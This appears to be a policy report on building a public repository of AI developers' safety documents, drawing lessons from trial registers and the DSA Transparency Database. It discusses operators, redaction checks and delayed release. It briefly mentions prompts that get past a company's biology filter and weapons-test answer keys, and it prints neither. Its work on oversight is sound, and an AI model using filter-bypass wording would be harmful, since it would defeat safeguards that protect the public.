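It is less clear whether the reports are complete or the companies' work is effective. *But did they really?*, which describes itself as the first comprehensive check on the platforms that signed, needed its own monitoring framework to assess the first reports. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) later reviewed how complete and verifiable the platforms' reports were, and surveyed experts, who judged the platforms' efforts "very limited". The experts often criticised initiatives by Meta and Google as superficial or symbolic, a criticism that could be fair even if a company had answered every question in the template.

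The code's main weakness is that companies can leave. When the Transparency Centre opened in February 2023, the European Commission said that Twitter's report was short of data. Twitter quit the code that May. When the Commission announced the next round, it named Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok as the major platforms taking part. Readers could easily see that Twitter was missing, but nobody could use the code to make it file a report.

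Companies can also stay in the code but drop some of its commitments. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would drop the fact-checking commitments before the code gained formal status under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. A company doesn't have to report on commitments it has dropped, so its next report can look complete even though it covers less.

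The Commission endorsed the code as a DSA code of conduct in February 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but the yearly independent audits that the DSA requires of the largest platforms also cover their commitments under such codes. The first reports under the new status came out in March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission announced signatories' first reports under Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2026). It is too early to tell whether audits will make the reports more reliable.

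### The database of moderation decisions

The DSA also created a much larger collection, the Transparency Database. If Instagram removes a post, for example, it must give the user a "statement of reasons" and send one to the database. Article 24(5) requires platforms to submit these statements to the database "without undue delay", as *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains. The duty has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and was later extended to all but the smallest. Platforms that break the DSA can be fined up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

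*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) covers the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023 to 2 January 2024. Eight social media platforms filed 353 million of these statements in that time, or 23.8% of the database, so the total was about 1.5 billion, or 15 million a day. Sixteen of the 17 platforms that the DSA first covered had filed at least one statement.

Nobody can read that many statements, so the database depends on structured fields. Platforms state, for example, what kind of restriction they imposed and whether they made the decision automatically. Only three of the fields hold free text. Researchers can count millions of decisions, but they learn little about why a platform made any particular one.

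The counts don't always match what the platforms say elsewhere. Facebook and Instagram described extensive use of fully automated moderation in their transparency reports, the periodic summaries that the DSA also requires, but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) lists this among several inconsistencies. The platforms may have used different definitions in the reports and the database, but an outsider can't tell which account is more accurate. The same paper notes that many platforms don't explain clearly how they compile the statistics in their reports.

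Researchers could find these mismatches because the platforms had to describe the same work in two public places. The studies don't show whether the database has made moderation fairer or more accurate.

### Would the same approach work for AI safety documents?

The trial registers worked best when sponsors had a clear duty and a fixed deadline, anyone could see what was missing, the data were structured, and someone in authority might act. The table applies these conditions to the documents that AI developers publish under California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

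| Condition | California | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Clear duty | Mostly, though developers may dispute what counts as deployment | No, because companies publish summaries only if "necessary" |
| Fixed deadline | Yes, by deployment | No |
| Visible absence | Yes for models released to the public, no for models used only internally | Partly, because companies needn't announce that they used an exemption |
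| Structured data | No | No |
| Sanction | Up to $1 million per violation | Uncertain for a missing summary |

Developers in Europe are in much the same position as American trial sponsors were before 2017, because the scope of the law is unclear. DeVito and colleagues point out that two studies of compliance at the time counted trials that the American law didn't cover. Anyone who listed missing EU summaries today could make the same mistake. Tidmarsh, who co-wrote a study of the 2017 rule, says reporting improved after it took effect, although many sponsors still didn't comply. The Commission could probably get some of the same benefit by explaining when it considers a summary "necessary".

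Deadlines should be easier to check for AI than for trials. The Oxford researchers relied on end dates that sponsors had to enter themselves and often left out. When a company releases a model to the public, everyone can see the date. The repository should record both the day people could first use the model and the day of the official launch, in case the company calls the first release a preview.

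A list of missing documents would probably add less for AI than it did in medicine. Hardly anyone could have checked 7,274 trials by hand, but there are so few frontier developers that a journalist can spot a missing report on a well-known model without a list, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The small number of developers also helps, because one official could write to all of them about every gap.

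AI safety documents are harder to fit into structured data than clinical trial results. Trial sponsors decide in advance which outcomes they will measure, and the EU rules require them to report all of those outcomes, so the results fit easily into a table. A system card also contains arguments, such as Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach the company's higher weapons threshold. A form that recorded only whether a model reached the threshold would leave out the reasoning that critics most need to examine.

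AI companies could still borrow the idea of listing outcomes in advance. A company could attach a one-page checklist to each system card, showing every test its framework promises, whether the company ran it, and the page with the result. If the company left out a promised test of cyberattack skills, readers would see the gap without searching 200 pages. Someone would still have to compare the checklist with the card, as the mismatch between Facebook's two accounts suggests. The repository's staff should at least open each file to check that its contents match its label, which would have caught some of the empty results documents on CTIS.

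The American trial law shows that large fines do little if companies don't expect to pay them. At the 2019 rate of $12,103 a day, a sponsor with one overdue trial could owe more in three months than California's maximum for a single violation. Many sponsors still reported late, because the FDA wasn't collecting the fines. California's lower maximum may matter less than whether the Attorney General writes to developers about specific missing documents. The record of the FDA's preliminary warnings suggests that such letters could work well. The FDA now publishes its warnings, but California's Attorney General won't confirm or deny investigations, so outsiders may not know whether the office has sent any letters.

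## Who should run the repository, and how should it handle confidential material?

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies agreed in Paris to create a "publicly accessible shared repository" (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The signatories promised to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. They suggested that the repository could hold testing protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results, but didn't list safety frameworks. They also didn't settle who would run it, who would pay for it or when it would open.

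The Dutch government lists nine governments that signed the declaration, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak.

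Five kinds of operator seem plausible: the EU's AI Office, the companies that signed the Code of Practice, an American state agency, an international body such as the OECD, and an independent non-profit.

### The companies' own taskforce

The Code's signatories already have a forum, the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up around the start of February 2026 and chairs. A handbook called the Vademecum contains the taskforce's rules of procedure and a list of its members. Most signatories have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). Members discuss how to apply the Code, comment on guidance and share research findings. The AI Office calls a meeting at least once a year, and members can ask for more. The Office has promised to register the meetings and issue high-level summaries, subject to commercial confidentiality.

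The Taskforce held its fourth meeting on 17 July 2026, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office explained how companies can learn about a model's risks from how people use it after release. Members also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which cover cases where a company might go ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has released one that may be unsafe. The AI Office said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

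Publishing safety documents doesn't seem to be part of the Taskforce's job, which is to help signatories apply the Code consistently. The Code doesn't require a central collection. The mandatory public disclosures discussed at the July meeting concerned copyright and the programs that collect web pages for training. Members could still use the Taskforce to agree on when a safety summary is "necessary", or on a common layout for summaries. Either would help whoever ran the repository.

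Werner compares the Taskforce to the permanent taskforce under the EU's disinformation code. The signatories of that code also built a public website for their reports, so the AI companies could do the same. But they would then have to record which of their own documents were missing. If Google failed to publish a summary, OpenAI and Microsoft would have to agree to say so on a website they shared with Google, knowing that it might later list their own omissions.

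### How the operators compare

The AI Office has much better access to the documents than any other candidate. Signatories of the GPAI Code of Practice must give it their full frameworks and model reports, and the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) includes instructions for submitting documents on models with systemic risk. The office can also demand documents from companies that have not signed the code. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* notes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their safety duties. The office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models.

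The AI Office is not required to run a repository of safety documents. If it ran one, it could include only the versions that companies publish themselves, because it has a duty of confidentiality.

Developers send American state agencies incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use, but keep the unredacted versions of their published documents. New York's Department of Financial Services is probably the most promising of these agencies, because its broad power to make rules might let it require a copy of everything a developer publishes. The OECD and non-profits have no such power and mostly see what companies choose to show them.

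None of the candidates is fully independent. The Commission doesn't depend on AI companies for money, but it promoted the Code, and a page full of missing summaries would embarrass it. The repository should help outsiders ask why the Commission hasn't acted on a complaint, which creates a conflict of interest if the Commission controls the entries. A non-profit avoids that conflict but may have others. METR, for example, tests models for some of the companies whose frameworks it lists. A non-profit should at least name its funders and refuse money from developers.

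The Commission and the OECD are the most likely to still maintain a website in ten years. A state agency should also last, but the federal government opposes state regulation of frontier AI and might succeed in limiting it. Non-profits often depend on grants that run out after a few years.

The staff time needed depends mainly on whether the operator checks redactions. Suppose 15 companies each release six models a year, for a total of 90 model reports. If cataloguing a report takes an hour, one person could catalogue them all in about two and a half weeks. Comparing each public version with the full report might take two days, or 180 working days in total, which is most of a full-time job. These are guesses, and the work would grow if hundreds of models crossed the EU's threshold. Even so, the repository would need only a small part of the staff that Pour Demain recommended for the AI Office.

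| Operator | Legal authority | Access to unredacted documents | Independence from developers | Permanence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Can demand documents, but has no explicit duty to run a repository | Best of the five | Good, though it has a stake in the Code | Good | Moderate if it checks redactions |
| Signatories, through the Taskforce | None | Each company has only its own | Poor | Weak, because membership is voluntary | Low for the public if companies pay |
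| US state agency | Strong within its state | Limited | Good | Fairly good, unless federal law intervenes | Low to moderate |
| OECD | None over companies | None beyond what companies submit | Good, though it answers to governments | Good | Low, because it already has a portal |
| Independent non-profit | None | Usually none | Depends on its funders | Weak without long-term funding | Low |

The AI Office looks like the best choice to run an official repository, as long as it doesn't hold the only copy. A non-profit could start collecting public documents now and keep its own copy after the official site opened. If the AI Office later removed an embarrassing entry, readers could still find it in the non-profit's copy. The non-profit could also grade the documents, which a regulator may prefer not to do if it might have to rule on them later.

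An EU repository would be politically difficult because American companies write many of the documents, and the US government might resent a European regulator keeping a public list of what those companies have failed to publish. The OECD would be a more neutral host, but it publishes companies' answers without checking them and would need new powers to do more.

### Why developers withhold material

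Developers have good reasons to keep some passages private. If a company published the exact wording that got past its biology filter, attackers would try that wording first. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon needs correct answers for grading, and publishing them could reveal the knowledge that the filter is supposed to block.

Two industry papers in the German parliament's lobby register give commercial reasons for confidentiality. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* objects to the amount of technical documentation required by an early draft of the Code. It says that trade secrets could include how a model's design departs from standard practice and information about each stage of its training. A competitor could save a lot of money by reading either.

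The same paper warns that people may misinterpret figures that companies have no standard way of measuring, such as the computing power needed to run a model. The usual remedy is to explain how the figures were measured. Anthropic's sandbox results for Mythos 5.2, for instance, would be easy to misread without the company's description of the test.

Developers may also be less candid if many people will read their reports. An engineer writing for the AI Office might admit that a safeguard failed in two trials out of ten and that nobody knows why. If journalists, competitors and opposing lawyers will also read that admission, the company's own lawyers will probably want to soften it. Holden Karnofsky described a similar pressure under Anthropic's old pledge to pause.

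Finally, writing these reports takes staff time. The draft of the Code called for companies to assess every six months whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they were following them. *Key opportunities for improvement* argues that this would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation" and proposes updates only when a model's risks change substantially.

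*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* similarly argues that companies might make fewer safety improvements if they had to update technical documentation for every minor adjustment to a model. For example, if a company can stop a model from giving a dangerous answer with an afternoon's work, but the fix requires a week of paperwork, the company may be tempted to hold the fix for the next big release.

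That is a good argument against requiring a new document after every small change. It is a weaker argument against a repository, because most of the files would already be public and storing them would take developers little time. The final Code also asks for less frequent assessments than the draft did. Neither paper estimates how many hours the reports would take, and the industry has an interest in making them sound burdensome.

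### Graded access and delayed release

A repository could use graded access, where anyone could read the public version, approved researchers could read more under strict conditions, and only the regulator would have everything. The conditions could resemble those in the Illinois audit law, which lets a company stop auditors from taking copies away.

The AI Act's confidentiality rules would prevent the AI Office from opening its files to researchers without signatories' consent, which a future revision of the Code could ask them to give. The repository's operator should choose the researchers, because a developer could leave out its harshest critics. The developer could still object for a stated reason, such as a researcher's job with a competitor.

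The repository could publish some confidential material after a delay. A company's plans for the next six months are valuable to competitors now but will matter much less in two years. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus will still be dangerous then, so delaying their publication doesn't help. For details of a safeguard, the waiting period should begin when the company stops using it. If the period began when the model was released, the details could come out while newer models still relied on the same safeguard.

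The table suggests how this might work for different kinds of material.

| Material | What everyone could read at first | Who could read the rest | When the rest could become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses in a safeguard | What the safeguard covers and how well it performed overall | Regulator and approved security researchers | After the company has replaced the safeguard |
| Questions and answers from a weapons test | What the test measures, the model's score and how human experts did | Regulator and a few approved specialists | Probably never |
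| Training methods | Only what readers need in order to understand the risks | Regulator | After a fixed period, such as two years |
| Development plans | Nothing | Regulator | After the company has released or abandoned the model |
| Internal disagreement about a release | The decision, the reasons for it and the main evidence against it | Regulator and auditors | Possibly never |

The loss of candour is the hardest of these problems to solve. Even if documents become public only after two years, staff may leave out their doubts. A company could keep drafts and names private and publish only the main evidence against its decision, but its lawyers might tone that down. But authors who expect experts to read their work may check it more carefully, and it's hard to know which effect would be stronger.

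The company should mark each removal and give a reason, as California already requires. A useful note might read "two paragraphs removed because they describe how to get around a filter still in use". Readers would learn roughly how much was missing and why, and could complain if the company withheld half the report as "commercially sensitive".

### Who can check a redaction?

The stated reason for a redaction can be false. Suppose a company removes a paragraph from its chapter on biological weapons, citing "public safety". The paragraph might contain laboratory instructions, or it might reveal that the testers ran out of time and skipped half the questions. Readers could not tell which from the public version.

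A non-profit with only the public version can check that the company gave a reason for a redaction, but not whether the reason is true. To check that, someone has to compare the public version with the full one. This comparison is even more important for summaries, because a summary may leave out a test without a visible gap, and readers can't ask about a test they don't know the company ran.

The AI Office could make the comparison for signatories, because it receives the full EU Model Report and can download the public version. For every missing passage, an official could ask whether the stated reason applies and whether the company could have removed less, perhaps only the name of a chemical. The official should then read the public version as a whole. A company might publish nine reassuring test results and withhold the tenth because the test involved a dangerous method. The company should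 keep the method secret but could still publish the result.

The AI Office might not be able to force the company to restore the missing result, because the promise to publish is in a voluntary code. But the Office could label the repository entry "compared with the full report" or "not yet compared". The AI Act's secrecy rules would probably allow such a label, because it would reveal nothing confidential about the report.

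State agencies in America couldn't routinely compare the published versions with the full ones without new rules, because developers keep the full versions. In Illinois, independent auditors will be able to compare the two from 2028, and a repository could link to their findings.

A company could also publish the file hash of its full report alongside the public version. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the contents, but if a court or another regulator later obtained the full report, it could recompute the hash and check whether the company had altered the text.

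Even the full report is the company's own account, and some of the company's most important choices may look like technical details. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it makes OpenAI less likely to underestimate the model. But a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for a model with the same abilities.

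Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points at which developers make such choices, and that developers explain what they decided at each one. She doesn't want the office to dictate those decisions. If the AI Office also ran the repository, it could turn the list into fields on the submission form. Readers could then compare how OpenAI and Anthropic treat refusals without searching each system card for the passage.

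Officials would still not know from this whether a company had described its tests truthfully. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier companies. Martino Lena considers this kind of access necessary, but not enough without comparable definitions.

### How documents get in, and how to correct them

The operator should accept submissions from companies and also search for documents itself. Companies know what they have published and which models it covers, so their submissions would make the records more accurate. But a repository that relied only on submissions would have gaps like the OECD portal's, where Meta and xAI have filed nothing. A weekly check of developers' websites would catch most of the documents companies forgot to send and some of the changes they didn't announce.

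The operator also needs the right to keep copies, because a document on a public website is usually still under copyright. Signatories could give permission once, for all their safety documents. For other companies' documents, the operator might need to rely on an exception in copyright law, or store only a hash and a link until it had permission.

When a developer corrects a document, the repository can treat the corrected document as a new version. If the mistake is in the catalogue, such as a system card linked to the wrong framework, the operator should fix it and add a dated note.

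Sometimes the operator will have to take a file down. A company might accidentally publish part of a weapons test, and the harm would grow the longer it stayed online. The operator could hide the file as soon as the company asked, then decide within a few working days whether the request was justified. It should leave the title, date and hash in place, so that a company couldn't use an emergency request to remove an embarrassing report without leaving a record.

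### Developers that signed nothing

A repository limited to the Code's signatories would leave out some of the most important models. *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), a newsletter issue on the Taskforce's launch, identified Meta and the Chinese developers as the notable non-signatories.

On 18 July 2025, Meta announced that it would not sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* notes that the Commission has promised stricter supervision of companies that don't sign. That may produce more documents for the AI Office, but it doesn't require companies to publish any safety summaries.

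Meta is nevertheless fairly easy to include. It has published a safety framework, and California's law applies to any large developer whose models pass the state's computing threshold. It has also joined the Trump administration's voluntary AI accord. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board-level review of their compliance by 31 January 2027. The White House's account of the meeting mentions no public filing. The repository's staff could note whether Meta has appointed an auditor and ask for any report the auditor is free to share.

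Chinese developers would have much emptier entries. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The researchers could match a published safety result to only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch.

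The companies may have run the tests privately, so these figures don't show that they skipped them. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, and 857 releases over more than five years probably include many small models that wouldn't have had a full system card in any country. It is more telling that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests covering cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

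The operator should choose which models to list based on their capabilities, and include them whether or not their developers have signed anything. The AI Office's list of models with systemic risk, if published, would be the obvious starting point. An entry for a new DeepSeek model might state that the developer hasn't signed the Code and that the operator has found no safety report.

Even DeepSeek has published a training-content summary, because the AI Act requires one. If the EU also wanted developers to publish safety summaries, the surest way would be to require them in the Act. Until then, the operator could invite Chinese companies to submit documents in Chinese, keep the originals and clearly mark any translation as unofficial.

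### One filing for several regulators

Developers would have more reason to cooperate if they could prepare one document for several jurisdictions. OpenAI already comes close with its Frontier Governance Framework, which serves as both its California framework and its public summary for the EU. According to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026), the company also outlined in July 2026 how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code.

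A developer could write a model report as a shared core with short sections for particular jurisdictions. The core would describe the model, the tests, the results, the safeguards and the external evaluators. The EU section would cover harmful manipulation, which the American definitions of catastrophic risk leave out. In every jurisdiction, the developer could also make its risk summaries machine-readable, as Illinois requires, and explain every redaction, as all three American laws require.

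The developer would submit the file once, and the repository would give it a permanent address that every regulator could use. For now, the developer would still have to publish the file on its own website, because the three American statutes require it. The developer would also have to send confidential reports to each authority separately, since a summary written for the AI Office may contain information that the developer has no duty to give California.

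Someone would need to design the common format. The Paris signatories want one for evaluation results and mention the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science as a body that could help make results comparable between countries. American and European companies might both find a format easier to accept if the network's members helped write it.

The thresholds are harder to reconcile. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines* urged the Commission to raise the EU's computing threshold to 10^26 operations, the number the American states use. Companies would then have to report on almost the same models in both places. But models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, which the state laws already miss, would no longer be presumed to carry systemic risk. Adding an "EU only" box to a shared form seems better than dropping these models.

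A single filing could also become as short as the least demanding law allows. The framework OpenAI wrote to meet legal requirements is already less specific about safeguards than its voluntary one. The repository should keep accepting the longer voluntary documents and link them to the legal filing for the same model.
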